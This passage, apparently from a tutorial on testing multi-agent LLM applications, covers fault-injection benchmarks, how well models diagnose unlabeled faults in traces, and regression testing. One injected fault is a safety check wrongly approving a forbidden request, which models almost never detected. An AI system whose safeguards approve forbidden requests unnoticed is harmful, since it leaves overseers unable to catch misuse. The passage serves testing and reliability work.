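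The test for leaked notes looks for verbs that don't belong, so Lynx Cortex warns that it can pass by coincidence if both sentences use the same verb. Learners finish by writing a short note on which failures their agent already handled, which needed code changes, and what else they should test. The exercise includes no data on how much learners gain from it.

### Finding a fault without its label

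Diagnosis is harder when nobody has told the developer what went wrong. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models can diagnose faults in that situation. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, is separate from AgentChaos and uses five multi-agent applications, which do tasks such as writing database queries or drafting a book. The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types, which produced 275 traces. They removed every label and sign of the injection, then asked five models to identify and locate the fault.

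The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the faulty component in 31% of the traces where there was one to find, and got both the type and the location right in 22%. Its results varied widely by type of fault:

| Fault | Evidence in the trace | Correct fault among its top three guesses, of 25 |
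|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | An error status | 24 |
| A request to another agent times out | A timeout error | 23 |
| A tool responds slowly | A delay of about 15 seconds | 11 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | A different recipient than in the clean run | 10 |
| A tool result contains altered content | A different result than in the clean run | 4 |
| The agent repeats the same call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
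| A safety check approves a forbidden request | An approval that should have been a refusal | 1 |
| An oversized response fills the model's input | Output much longer than in the clean run | 0 |

When a request was wrongly approved, the models usually judged that the run had no fault, because the approval looked like any other. AgentChaos had similarly found that automated diagnosis rarely identified truncated replies.

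The result for repeated calls is odd because the traces included a count of identical calls. A few lines of ordinary code could have flagged the repeats, but Zhang and colleagues left such rules for later work. Their scores therefore measure general-purpose models without special tools, and stronger models may do better. No people took part, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a trained developer would do.

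Adding a clean trace of the same task helped models diagnose some faults. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, it raised the share of cases with the correct fault in the top three by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. It didn't help with wrongly approved requests, because the safety check had also approved the request in the clean run. Results for altered content got worse by 5 to 15 points across the models tested. A learner who compares traces side by side should likewise expect to notice an unusual delay more easily than a believable wrong value.

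Traces can also be too long to read. Half of the full traces exceeded about 108,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book. Zhang and colleagues condensed each step to one line with its duration, the size of its output and a short preview. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well with the condensed traces, at roughly a ninth of the cost. But when the researchers reran it on the same traces, its first choice changed in 48% of cases. A developer who asks a model for a diagnosis should ask more than once, then test the answer by removing the suspected cause.

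### From a found failure to a regression test

After fixing a failure, a team can keep the fault injection that exposed it as a regression test and rerun it after every change to check that the failure hasn't come back. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends running such tests automatically and blocking the release of any version that handles failures worse than before. The team should add tests after each real incident, and should also test disruptions in which every tool works, such as a late approval or a change in the format of incoming data.

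tianpan.co objects that a regression test for an agent covers only one of the many paths a run could take, and that teams tend to repair the exact failure they saw. This is a good reason to repeat each test, since an unrepaired agent that mishandles a fault in one run out of ten would pass a single test 90% of the time. The test should also check the outcome, such as a single charge and an honest message, and allow any reasonable route to it.

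Repeating a test doesn't help if the repair fits only that test. After the writer agent invented a surprise that was missing from the notes, AgentKit added a check that the notes contain all the required fields. The published code checks only for the name of each field, so notes with an empty "surprise" field would still pass, and the writer might invent one again. The original test wouldn't reveal this because it removes the field entirely.

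A team can look for such narrow repairs by keeping a few variants hidden from whoever makes the repair. If the repaired pipeline passes the original test in 20 of 20 runs but a hidden variant in only 8 of 20, the repair probably fixes the example rather than its cause. The team should also repeat the clean runs, because an overly strict check can block ordinary requests.

Hidden variants are still limited to faults that someone on the team has thought of. A developer who has practised only with timeouts may learn to handle them very well and never question a stale timetable. Real incidents reveal faults that nobody on the team would have invented, and AWS advises reviewing them every quarter for new tests. A colleague from outside the team can also suggest such faults, because they don't share the team's assumptions about which parts of the pipeline always work.
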